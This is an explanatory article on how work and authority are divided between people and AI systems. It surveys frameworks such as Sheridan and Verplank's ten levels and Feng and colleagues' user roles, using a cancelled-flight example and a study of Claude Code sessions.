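# Human-AI collaboration modes, and whether an AI system should switch between them

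## What a collaboration mode is

A collaboration mode is a settled division of work and authority between a person and an AI system for some stretch of a task. A chatbot that answers questions when asked operates in one mode. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. A coding agent that stops for approval before each change to a file operates in a second mode, and one that works through the night unsupervised operates in a third. All three can use the same underlying model, but they differ in how much work and authority the person has handed over, and on what terms.

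Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. They called it function allocation, which means deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) traces the idea that the division might change during use to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The investigators found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. One of them, William Rouse, came to ask why a job should belong strictly to one party when either could often do it acceptably. The same question now applies to ordinary consumer software, where an assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a credit card could either advise or act.

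A collaboration mode is defined by who decides what to do, who carries it out, and who can stop or reverse it. These roles can be split between the person and the machine. With a thermostat, a person chooses the temperature and a machine maintains it. With satellite navigation, the machine picks the route, and the person drives and can ignore the directions at any junction.

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) makes similar distinctions for automation in general. Assignment is which party performs a task, and authority is how much control a party has over how the task is done, including the power to reassign it. The paper also includes responsibility, meaning who answers for the outcome. The three questions leave responsibility out because it can't be determined from how the work runs. For example, an office clerk may have to get a colleague home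 tonight but only be allowed to approve whatever flight the booking software picks. The clerk answers for a result that someone else's rules may make impossible, which Feigh and colleagues call an authority–responsibility double bind.

*SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks with generative AI, distinguishes automation, augmentation and collaboration by who holds control and who is responsible for the knowledge involved, rather than by how sophisticated the tool is. It defines automation as handing over initiative and intermediate decisions for well-specified routines whose failures are bounded and recoverable. In collaboration, the person keeps control of the goals, the constraints, the standards for judging the work and the final endorsement. (The term "collaboration mode" uses the word more broadly and includes automation.) By this measure, a person hands over more control to a simple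 script that deletes old files every night than to a highly capable model that only answers questions.

### The cancelled flight

Suppose that at 2 p.m. an airline cancels a traveller's 7 p.m. flight from Denver to Boston. Her AI assistant has access to her airline account, calendar and credit card. It could respond in at least four ways.

| What the assistant does | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who can stop or reverse it |
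| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the options | The traveller | The traveller | The traveller |
| Drafts a rebooking | The traveller, starting from the draft | The assistant fills in the form, the traveller submits it | The traveller, by not submitting |
| Proposes one and waits for approval | The assistant picks, the traveller approves | The assistant | The traveller, by withholding approval |
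| Rebooks and reports | The assistant | The assistant | The traveller, afterwards, if the fare and the airline allow it |

Airlines already use versions of most of these modes. The assistant described in Delta's *More control, fewer taps* can explain what changed, help a customer find alternative flights, and rebook or cancel within the chat. The app described in American Airlines' *Turning disruptions into decisions* (2026) has two quite different modes. It may offer a customer a guided way to rebook, or tell them that the airline is already working on an alternative.

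American also rebooks passengers without asking them. Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, describes the airline's tool AURA (Automated ReAccommodation), which predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them before they do. In August 2026 it moved two passengers, the columnist Marc Thiessen and the media consultant Beverly Hallberg, whose connecting flights turned out to be late as well. Hallberg phoned the airline during a long wait on the tarmac to restore the original booking. Her case shows why the third question has to cover both stopping and reversing a change, since she had no chance to stop this one but could reverse it.

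The best mode for the Denver traveller depends on her circumstances. It helps to vary these one at a time, using invented numbers.

In one case that favours asking, a traveller who needs a replacement flight is sitting at the gate with her phone in her hand. The best replacement is a $400 non-refundable ticket on another airline, and the assistant has no record of what she would want. She might rather stay the night and see a friend, or fly to Providence. If there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant's pick is wrong for her, booking without asking carries an expected loss of $80 (a fifth of $400), while asking takes her a minute. The assistant should propose the ticket and wait for her answer, or just lay out the options.

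If the new ticket is refundable and the AI picks the wrong flight, she only has to cancel it, a bother equivalent to losing perhaps $10. The expected loss falls to $2, so rebooking without asking is about as good as asking, and may well be better if seats are selling quickly.

The new ticket has to be the one that varies here, because the old one makes no difference. When an airline cancels a flight, a US passenger who chooses not to travel gets her money back even on a non-refundable fare, under the rules in the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds*. She loses that refund if she takes an alternative flight from the same airline, so even a "free" rebooking closes off an option. The 24-hour rule wouldn't help if she bought a seat for tonight by mistake. It requires airlines to offer either free cancellation or a free hold for a day, but only on tickets bought at least seven days before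 departure, and it doesn't apply to online travel agencies.

**Her attention.** If she is in a meeting until four o'clock with her phone off, asking her about the $400 non-refundable ticket means waiting two hours. If there is an even chance that the last seat sells in that time, and losing it means a $250 hotel room, waiting has an expected loss of $125. Booking without her has an expected loss of $80, a fifth of the fare, so the assistant does better to book. At a fare of $900, that loss would be $180, and it would do better to wait. The original airline's offer may also expire. The US Department of Transportation lets airlines set a deadline for accepting an alternative flight, and a passenger who never responds gets a refund instead of a seat.

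The assistant could send a message that it will book at half past two unless she objects, but with her phone off she can't object, so this would amount to rebooking and reporting. Human-factors researchers call it management by exception when a machine goes ahead unless someone objects, and management by permission when it needs a yes first. Feigh and colleagues point out that the same party does the work under both, and only who has final authority changes.

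**Her preferences.** Suppose her phone is back on, the ticket still costs $400, and the assistant has records of thirty earlier trips, all of which ended with her taking the last nonstop home. The chance of a wrong pick falls to something like one in fifty, and the expected loss to $8. She can still easily spare a minute, so it might be right to propose one flight for her approval, but a list of eleven options would be a nuisance. If she were also in the meeting, there would be a strong case for just booking the flight.

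These sums leave out that some people want to make a choice themselves even where a machine would make it well. Thiessen complained to American, "Since when do you change my itinerary without asking?", which is an objection to losing the decision, whatever the new itinerary was like. It isn't obvious how much weight to give this preference. The sums also assume the odds are known, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate them and find out about the meeting.

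### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive arrangements

If the best mode changes with circumstances, the mode in use may need to change too. A fixed allocation doesn't allow this, because the designer sets the division of work before use. Inagaki uses airliners to show how restrictive this can be. An airliner has automation for lateral navigation (where the aircraft is heading) and vertical navigation (how high it is). Pilots usually handle both at takeoff. In the climb they may hand over only vertical navigation, in cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take one back. Under a fixed allocation, the designer would have only four options: automate neither function, both, only lateral navigation, or only vertical navigation, for the whole of every flight. Inagaki thinks none of the four is practical.

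Two kinds of system allow the collaboration mode to change during use. In an adaptable system the person changes the mode, while an adaptive system changes it automatically. Fischer (2023), in *Adaptive and Adaptable Systems*, applies this contrast to software generally. Adaptive systems alter their own behaviour using models of the user and the task, whereas users adjust, modify and extend adaptable systems themselves, partly to deal with things that no designer foresaw.

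For the Denver traveller, a fixed assistant would always propose and wait, even when she was in a meeting. An adaptable assistant would have a setting that she could switch to "book without asking, up to $500" before the meeting. An adaptive assistant would find the meeting in her calendar and switch modes for her. The calendar entry would be the trigger, the signal that causes an adaptive system to change mode.

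Standing rules are harder to classify because the user and the system share the decision to switch modes. Suppose a user writes a rule in January ("when I'm in a meeting, book without asking") and the assistant applies it in June. She chose the rule, but the assistant judges when it applies and makes the switch, so it counts as adaptive. How much control she keeps depends on how well the assistant can tell a meeting from a lunch she wouldn't mind interrupting.

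Mixed initiative is a further possibility, in which either party may propose or start a change in who does what. The assistant might write at five to two, "You have a meeting until four. Shall I handle any flight changes on my own until then?" This differs from the propose-and-wait mode in the table because the assistant is proposing a mode rather than a flight. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) recommends a cautious form of mixed initiative, in which the system offers light suggestions, defaults, or information about what each party is good at, and the user keeps the final say over the division of work.

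The older literature does not keep to these definitions. Feigh and colleagues discuss adaptable and adaptive systems together because their catalogue of possible changes applies to both. Inagaki calls an allocation adaptive if it has criteria for when to reassign a function, whether the human or the computer applies them. In one example that his definition excludes, a crew has prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force a switch to the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for one. The pilots have to disengage the autopilot and fly the approach manually. Inagaki calls this allocation dynamic rather than adaptive because nobody changed the division of work to make it better or safer. Something similar happens when an AI service goes down and its user finishes the job by hand.

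More recent writing on AI leans towards adaptive modes. *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026), on parents who use AI while talking with their children, argues that software should keep inferring and updating the collaboration mode from signals such as the stage of the conversation and the state of the parent and the child, rather than treat the mode as a static interface setting. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) say an adaptive system must continuously assess the state of the people, the task and the surroundings, decide whether and how to step in when its information is incomplete, and revise the working relationship as the two sides gain experience of each other. Revising the relationship can change the mode lastingly, not just for one session. For example, an assistant might propose bookings and wait for approval on the first ten trips, then stop asking about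 aisle seats from the eleventh.

### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a machine can divide a job by working on it together or by taking turns. Inagaki, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, calls the first sharing control and the second trading it. When they share control, both work on a single function at the same time. One may extend what the other can do, as power steering does for a driver, or lighten the other's load, as a lane-keeping system does by adding a little torque to the steering wheel to help hold the car near the centre of the lane. They may also split the function into parts, so that the driver steers while the computer controls the speed. When they trade control, they alternate, and only one is responsible for the function at any moment. Airline pilots trade control when they hand navigation to the automation in cruise and take it back for the descent.

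The Denver traveller and the assistant could share the work of rearranging the trip, with her ringing the hotel about a late checkout while the assistant searches for seats. They could also trade the work, with her starting the search herself, handing it over at two when her meeting begins and picking it up again at four.

A shared arrangement can stay in one mode from start to finish. A trade changes who carries out the work, so it is a change of mode. It raises the practical questions of when the handover happens, who takes over and, as Inagaki stresses, who makes that decision. Whoever takes over also has some catching up to do. At four o'clock, the traveller needs to learn what the assistant has searched, held or bought before she can sensibly do anything else.

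### Who should choose the mode

There are four main views on who should choose the mode. The first is that the designer should choose in advance, so that people always know what the system will do and what it will leave to them. The second is that the person should choose, because the task is theirs and they know things about it that the system does not. The third is that the system should choose, because it can respond to a change in circumstances when the person is too busy to manage it or has not noticed it. The fourth is that nobody should choose a mode, because a system that is trying to satisfy a person's goals, and is uncertain what they are, will have reason to ask when the answer could change what it does, and otherwise to act.

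## How frameworks classify the division of work

Choosing a mode requires a way to tell modes apart and compare how much each leaves to the machine. Most frameworks use a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. They differ in what they measure, so the same assistant can rank in the middle of one scale and near the top of another.

### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. In the 1970s, divers were nearing the depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied a compromise, a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls remotely with a computer's help. They described ten ways to divide the work between the operator and the computer. The table lists these levels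 roughly as later writers give them and shows how the Denver traveller's assistant would work at each one.

| Level | What the computer does | The cancelled flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | She searches and books by herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every seat to Boston |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows her three flights |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a flight, and she books it |
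| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It books once she says yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It books at half past two unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books and sends her the itinerary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It books, and she finds out when she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It books, and messages her if it rates the change as important |
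| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It books, and nothing she says makes any difference |

Explaining the options is level 2 or 3, proposing a flight and waiting for approval is level 5, and rebooking and reporting is level 7. Drafting a rebooking is closest to level 4, but the assistant has also filled in the form, and the scale has no level for carrying out part of an action. Level 6 differs from level 7 only while the traveller has her phone on.

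The levels are in a sensible order, but the steps between them differ in size and kind. Moving from level 4 to level 5 lets the assistant spend the traveller's money, while moving from level 7 to level 9 changes only what she hears afterwards.

### A level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps the levels but no longer assigns a single one to the whole system. It splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision, and the designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the cancelled flight, acquiring information includes noticing the cancellation and finding out which seats are left. Analysis is working out which of those seats would get the traveller home tonight, and at what cost. Deciding is choosing a seat, and acting includes paying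 for it.

The US Army's THAAD system, which shoots down ballistic missiles, shows why the split is useful. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it as highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a response, but not in carrying out the response, which a person controls. An AI assistant that picks a flight and waits for approval divides the work in much the same way.

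*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of the reverse profile, a system that carries out an action entirely by itself once the user has decided on it (level 10) but only suggests what the user might learn from the data (level 4). A travel assistant of this kind would let the traveller choose from a full list of flights and then handle the entire booking. On a single scale, it would probably fall in the middle, next to an assistant that chooses the flight and leaves the traveller to authorise the payment.

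Experiments suggest that the stage can matter more than the level. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a study by Rovira and colleagues in which participants in a simulated battle identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. The other versions recommended pairings, showing either a ranked list of all of them, the top three, or only the best one.

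Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the bare facts did, and the single best pick helped most. But when the software was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation, though not with the facts alone. Confining the automation to an earlier stage therefore protected people from bad advice, but lowering its level by showing a ranked list instead of a single answer did not. The harm was also greater when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to over-reliance, since people who rarely see an error stop looking for one. They recommend automating the acquisition and analysis of information as far as is useful, and keeping the automation of risky decisions moderate unless the software is perfectly reliable.

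It isn't clear how far this advice applies to chatbots. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for untrained people and on any subject, whereas researchers established the classic effects of automation with trained operators in narrow domains. A traveller who types "get me home tonight" may receive the search, the comparison and the choice in one paragraph, without a list of facts she could have used to disagree.

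### The job left to the user

Another approach classifies a system by what its user still has to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They separate autonomy from capability. A program that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background all day, while an agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, even if it is far more capable. They name five user roles, ordered from least to most agent autonomy.

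An **operator** plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it. The agent may offer something unprompted, but it does nothing until the user accepts, so the user stays in control. Microsoft Copilot is one of the framework's examples. The traveller is in this role when she asks the assistant to explain her options.

A **collaborator** plans and works alongside the agent. Feng and colleagues imagine a user who wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, then hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. Control passes in both directions, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment, which requires a record of progress that both can see. The traveller would be a collaborator if she rang the hotel while the assistant looked for seats. (OpenAI's product called Operator belongs here, despite its name.)

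When the user is a **consultant**, the agent runs the project and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may not be able to take it over or edit it directly. The user therefore regains control mostly when the agent asks for something, and a badly timed question can waste the user's help. Such an agent might ask the traveller whether she would rather get home tonight or save money, then find a flight to match. Google's Gemini Deep Research was an example in 2025.

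The agent contacts an **approver** only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for something consequential. The user may have specified beforehand which actions need approval. In the report example, a consultant might have to describe what the finished document should look like, while an approver confirms or rejects a format the agent proposes. A traveller is also an approver when the agent proposes a flight and waits for their approval.

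Finally, an **observer** can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off switch. A traveller whose assistant rebooks and then reports is close to an observer, but can still tell the assistant to cancel the new ticket and try again.

Proposing an action and waiting for approval is at level 5 of 10 for Sheridan and Verplank but at level 4 of 5 for Feng and colleagues, because the older scale describes a single decision and the newer one describes the user's role across a whole job. An assistant that handles a cancelled trip from start to finish and asks one question along the way leaves its user very little to do, even if the question is important.

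The same term can mean different things in different frameworks. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the five roles with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which goes from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Terms in the earlier scheme describe the AI system, so a "consultant" is an AI system that gives advice, not a person who does. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) also reverses the order of the levels, with the top of its Human Agency Scale reserved for tasks that need continuous human involvement.

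Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, but it doesn't fit their definition well. A tester first runs the agent with no help from a user, then adds approvals, then advice and so on, until the agent passes some threshold of success. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But this depends on the agent's capability as well as its design. If an upgrade to the underlying model lets the agent finish alone where it used to need advice, its measured autonomy rises, even if nobody has changed how often it is supposed to ask.

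### Broad modes and observed working styles

Some schemes use only broad categories. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes three modes from a framework by Fragiadakis and colleagues. In the AI-centric mode, the system leads and needs little human input. In the human-centric mode, human oversight is central and people use AI as an auxiliary tool, for instance on repetitive or data-heavy work. In the symbiotic mode, the person and the system share decisions and give each other feedback.

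Rebooking without asking is clearly AI-centric, and explaining the options is human-centric. The symbiotic mode is harder to define because "sharing decisions" doesn't specify who has the final say in a disagreement, which is often the most important thing to know about a mode. For example, the traveller might want the late nonstop while the assistant recommends the early connection.

These frameworks all describe arrangements that a designer could build. Steven Randazzo and colleagues instead studied how people work with AI. Their working paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, is named after the three styles they found among consultants solving a problem with generative AI. Fortune's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* reports that the study analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between the consultants and the AI.

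About 60% were cyborgs, who used AI at every step, broke complex tasks into pieces for it, challenged its answers and checked the results. Another 14% were centaurs, who used AI for particular subtasks, such as gathering information on methods or polishing their own drafts, but kept control of the overall problem. The remaining 27% were self-automators, who handed almost the whole task to AI. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) According to MIT Sloan, the self-automators' results were quick and polished but lacked depth, and the researchers suspect that their share is higher among knowledge workers in general. Harvard D^3, a research institute at the university, suggests that the most valuable professionals may be those who can switch between styles.

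All three styles are possible with the same chatbot. Its designers may have meant the user to be an operator who plans the work and judges each answer, but a self-automator pastes in the assignment and sends off whatever comes back. The design limits what a person can hand over, and within those limits the person's habits determine the mode. The assistant would work the same way whether the traveller studied a proposed itinerary for five minutes or pressed "approve" without reading it.

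| Framework | What it classifies | Categories | Proposing a flight and waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank | What the computer does about one decision | Ten levels | Level 5 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The same, stage by stage | A level each for acquiring, analysing, deciding and acting | High until the payment, which waits for her |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's job over a whole task | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | Approver |
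| Fragiadakis and colleagues | Who leads | AI-centric, human-centric, symbiotic | Unclear, since the assistant picks and she has the last word |
| Randazzo and colleagues | How people behave | Cyborg, centaur, self-automator | Depends on how closely she checks |

### What a level leaves out

One objection to scales is that a single number hides several divisions of work. The survey of explainable AI found many studies in which software did the whole analysis and the user only accepted or rejected a recommendation, an arrangement it classes as level 4. Their findings still differed on whether experts in the subject relied too readily on the software, so knowing the level was evidently not enough to predict how people would behave.

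*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change the collaboration itself, for example by altering the workflow or who takes part. Including the last of these is useful because most of the other frameworks describe who does what within a mode, but not who can change the mode.

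Hasan and colleagues then combine the four kinds of authority into five levels, and allow the AI to change the collaboration only at the highest. These levels leave out some ordinary systems. For example, a travel assistant might switch by itself between listing flights and recommending one, but never be able to book anything. None of the five levels describes this assistant, because it can change the collaboration but has no authority to act.

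A deeper objection is that dividing up tasks is the wrong way to think about automation, however many dimensions one uses. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, raise it against lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which the title abbreviates as MABA-MABA. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace these lists to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 proposed comparing people with machines to decide which functions each should perform. The method assumes that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. Dekker and Woods argue that automation instead transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to get people and automation to work well together.

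Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of operating theatres where anaesthetic teams had new technology for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. Its standard display made rapid changes in blood pressure hard to follow. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the readings to a particular window and opened it. They did this so regularly that the teams called the result the "normal" screen. A chart allocating tasks between the staff and the machine would have omitted this work, because nobody had planned for it.

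The traveller's remaining work changes too. When she searched for flights herself, she learned that the last nonstop was nearly full, or that flying to Providence would save her $200. If the assistant searches, she has to judge its proposal without having seen any of that, and if she is careful she may repeat half the search to check it.

Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the four-stage model, agree that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and they give this as a reason to choose levels with care. The dispute is over whether a model of levels can predict the changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, doubt that it can. They agree with Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in these systems, and that there is a frustrating gap between the predictions and what happens in practice.

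The main argument for keeping scales is that people need to compare tasks. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about how much autonomy they would give AI in work as varied as fixing bugs and mentoring colleagues. The researchers rejected the four-stage model because they wanted one level per task that they could compare across all these kinds of work, and instead used five levels adapted from a scale by Endsley and Kiris. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) uses a four-level scale to compare tasks across occupations and countries. At its highest level, an agent needs only a goal and the right access to finish a task to the standard of a competent worker.

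The five user roles are also useful for comparing products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents. The index's website (AI Agent Index, 2025) puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Enterprise agents get two ratings, levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. The double rating shows that a level applies to a product in a particular use.

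Scales seem less reliable as a guide to risk. Regulators need some way to define which systems a rule covers, and Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that would cap an agent's level. But they also observe that an agent that can earn money by itself is about as risky as one that needs one click of approval to do so, though the two sit at different levels.

The survey of Microsoft developers illustrates a benefit and a drawback of using a single scale. The scale made comparison possible, and most developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight. But Choudhuri and colleagues also looked separately at the step from AI that advises to AI that produces the work, and at the step where the developer's sign-off becomes optional. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on it, whereas those who identified with a task were less likely to let AI make the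 decisions. An average level would conceal that people had different reasons for stopping at different points.

### The division of work in Claude Code

These frameworks can be applied to data from real work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions cover the goal, the general approach and the standard for calling the work finished, while execution decisions cover details such as which files to edit, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

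No single level fits this split, because the person is something like an operator in planning and something like an approver, or even an observer, in execution. The four-stage model doesn't capture it either, because choosing an approach and choosing which file to edit both belong to the deciding stage and differ mainly in how much depends on them. The traveller's nearest equivalent would be to decide that she must be home tonight for under $500 and leave the airline, route and seat to the assistant.

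Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took between instructions, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude averaged around ten and sometimes took more than a hundred. The average was about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Experts had the agent do more per prompt than novices did, even though experts are better able to catch its mistakes. In typical sessions with people whom the model rated as novices, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. This is possibly because experts specify more in advance. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce. After an instruction like that,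 Claude can do a lot of work before it reaches a choice the accountant would care about. If this is right, a long run of unsupervised actions can be a sign that the person has kept control of what matters, and measuring autonomy by the time between check-ins would be misleading in such cases.

The gap between novices and experts shrinks, though, when Anthropic adjusts for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the person's occupation and the model family. Each step up its five-point scale of expertise then goes with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. The unadjusted increase, from 5 actions to 12, is 140%.

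Expertise was also associated with better results. Among similar sessions, 15% of those rated novice reached "verified success", compared with 28–33% of those rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. This doesn't show that novices would do better by giving Claude longer runs of work, because experts may succeed by knowing what to ask for.

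All of this rests on a model's reading of transcripts. Claude rated expertise by how precise people's directions were, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Precise directions might lead to longer runs of work regardless of how well the person knows the subject, so part of the link between expertise and delegation may come from how Anthropic measured expertise.

The split of decisions is uncertain for a different reason. If Claude proposes a database and the user types "ok", that would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the classifier has to credit the decision to either Claude or the user. If many planning decisions are made this way, the 70% could change considerably depending on the rule for crediting them. A share of decisions also gives the choice of a database the same weight as the choice of a file name, unless the classifier excludes the file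 name as not meaningful.

Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatically recorded data, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but provides little evidence about who made the decisions. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though two models could make the same mistake. Anthropic warns that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide a definitive check.

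The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Since no person is there to make decisions, Claude's share of decisions across all use is probably higher than these figures show.

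## The case for fixing the mode in advance

The Claude Code users decided how to divide the work as they went along. The designer could instead fix the division before anyone uses the system, as could an employer who deploys it or a regulator who limits what designers and employers may do. The case for fixing it in advance rests on how people learn, how engineers test systems, and who is responsible when a system fails.

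A fixed arrangement reduces the risk of mode confusion, a false belief about which mode a system is in. If a traveller's assistant always proposes a flight and waits for her approval, she knows that it hasn't booked anything when she hears nothing from it. If it sometimes books by itself, silence could mean that it has found nothing or that it has bought her a $400 ticket. The heart-surgery teams' "normal" screen suggests that people value constancy, although it was a display and not a division of authority.

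A fixed mode is also easier to test. If the assistant may never pay without approval, a tester can run a few thousand bookings and look for a payment that nobody approved. If the assistant decides when to ask, the tester also has to check that it recognises when it should ask and that nothing goes wrong in the handover. A rule with just three yes-or-no conditions allows eight combinations and 56 possible moves from one to another.

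Responsibility is clearer for a similar reason. If the traveller approves a flight to the wrong city, the mistake is at least partly hers, and if the assistant buys one she never approved, the fault lies with the company that built it. It is harder to say who is at fault when an assistant that can switch modes books without asking because her calendar showed her in a meeting that had finished early. But a clear rule can put responsibility in the wrong place. A reviewer who needs two minutes to check an AI-written reply can get through about 200 in a seven-hour day, so an employer who sends her 1,000 a day makes her answerable for about 800 that she has no time to check.

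Fixing the mode may also cost less than it appears to. On the earlier figures, an assistant that waits for the traveller during her meeting costs her $45 more than one that books without her ($125 against $80). If she is out of reach for one cancellation in ten, that averages $4.50 per cancellation. An assistant that switched modes would save this only if it judged her availability well, because each time it wrongly decided she was out of reach, it would needlessly expose her to the $80 loss. If it made this mistake in more than one in sixteen of the cases where she could have answered, she would be better off with the fixed rule.

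### Matching modes to tasks

Advocates of fixed modes propose different modes for different tasks. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by complexity and by risk, meaning the harm an error would do, and assigns the AI one of three roles. The AI works autonomously on simple, low-risk tasks, such as approving a routine request for time off. It assists with tasks in the middle, such as inspecting infrastructure, where people make the decisions at set points. For complex, high-stakes tasks, such as a difficult diagnosis, a person leads and the AI takes an adversarial role, looking for reasons the person might be wrong.

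The adversarial role has no obvious place on a scale of automation, since the AI takes over none of the work and may add to it. Risky but simple tasks, such as dispensing medication, get strict human checks even when a machine does part of the job. People's preferences can override the grid. For example, a parent may want to read the bedtime story no matter how well software could do it.

Some of the framework's own evidence counts against sorting tasks this way. Afroogh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The type of task affected the result, but which party was better alone mattered far more. Combining them helped when the person was better and hurt when the AI was. A grid of risk and complexity doesn't account for which party is better, and that can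 change with each new model, so a role that suited a task in 2025 may not suit it now.

Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, derive six modes from customer-service and maintenance software by Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The choice among them depends on the task's complexity, novelty and risk, the system's reliability, and the workload and attention that each mode demands of people.

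| Mode | Division of work | Suited to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-augmented | The person does the task, and the AI supplies information and suggestions | Novel or very complex tasks |
| Human-in-command | The AI drafts a full answer, and a person must approve it | The riskiest tasks, in low volumes |
| Human-in-the-process | The AI runs the workflow, except for steps reserved for a person | Workflows with a step that needs human judgement or physical work |
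| Human-in-the-loop | The AI works alone and hands over when its confidence is low | Many routine requests with a few hard ones |
| Human-on-the-loop | The AI works alone, and a supervisor can step in | Moderately complex tasks that someone can watch |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI does everything unsupervised | Simple, repetitive tasks whose errors are easy to reverse |

These factors can conflict. Human-in-command is the mode for the riskiest work, but it requires the most attention per item, and the scheme has no rule for work that is both risky and plentiful. The standard for leaving people out altogether, accuracy above 95%, also seems low for some of the uses it covers. One of the examples is Microsoft software that predicts machine failures from sensor readings, then orders parts and schedules a technician. At 96% accuracy, it would get 40 out of every 1,000 cases wrong.

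Wulf and colleagues worked from public material about the products and did not measure how well any mode performed, so their scheme is better evidence of what vendors offer than of which modes work well.

### Screening patients

A medical study that Afroogh and colleagues rely on gives a more exact argument for matching. In *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, Dai and Singh (2024) consider a clinic where a specialist and an AI system can each diagnose a patient. The clinic can use the AI as a gatekeeper, so that the specialist sees only the patients it flags, use it for a second opinion after the specialist's diagnosis, or not use it at all.

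The study is a mathematical model, and it assumes anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first judgement one receives. If the AI finds that a patient is ill and the specialist then disagrees, the specialist's diagnosis prevails with probability

min{1, (1 − p)(1 − β) / (p(1 − α))}

where p is the chance that the patient has the disease, α is the share of ill patients the specialist correctly identifies, and β is the share of healthy patients the AI correctly clears.

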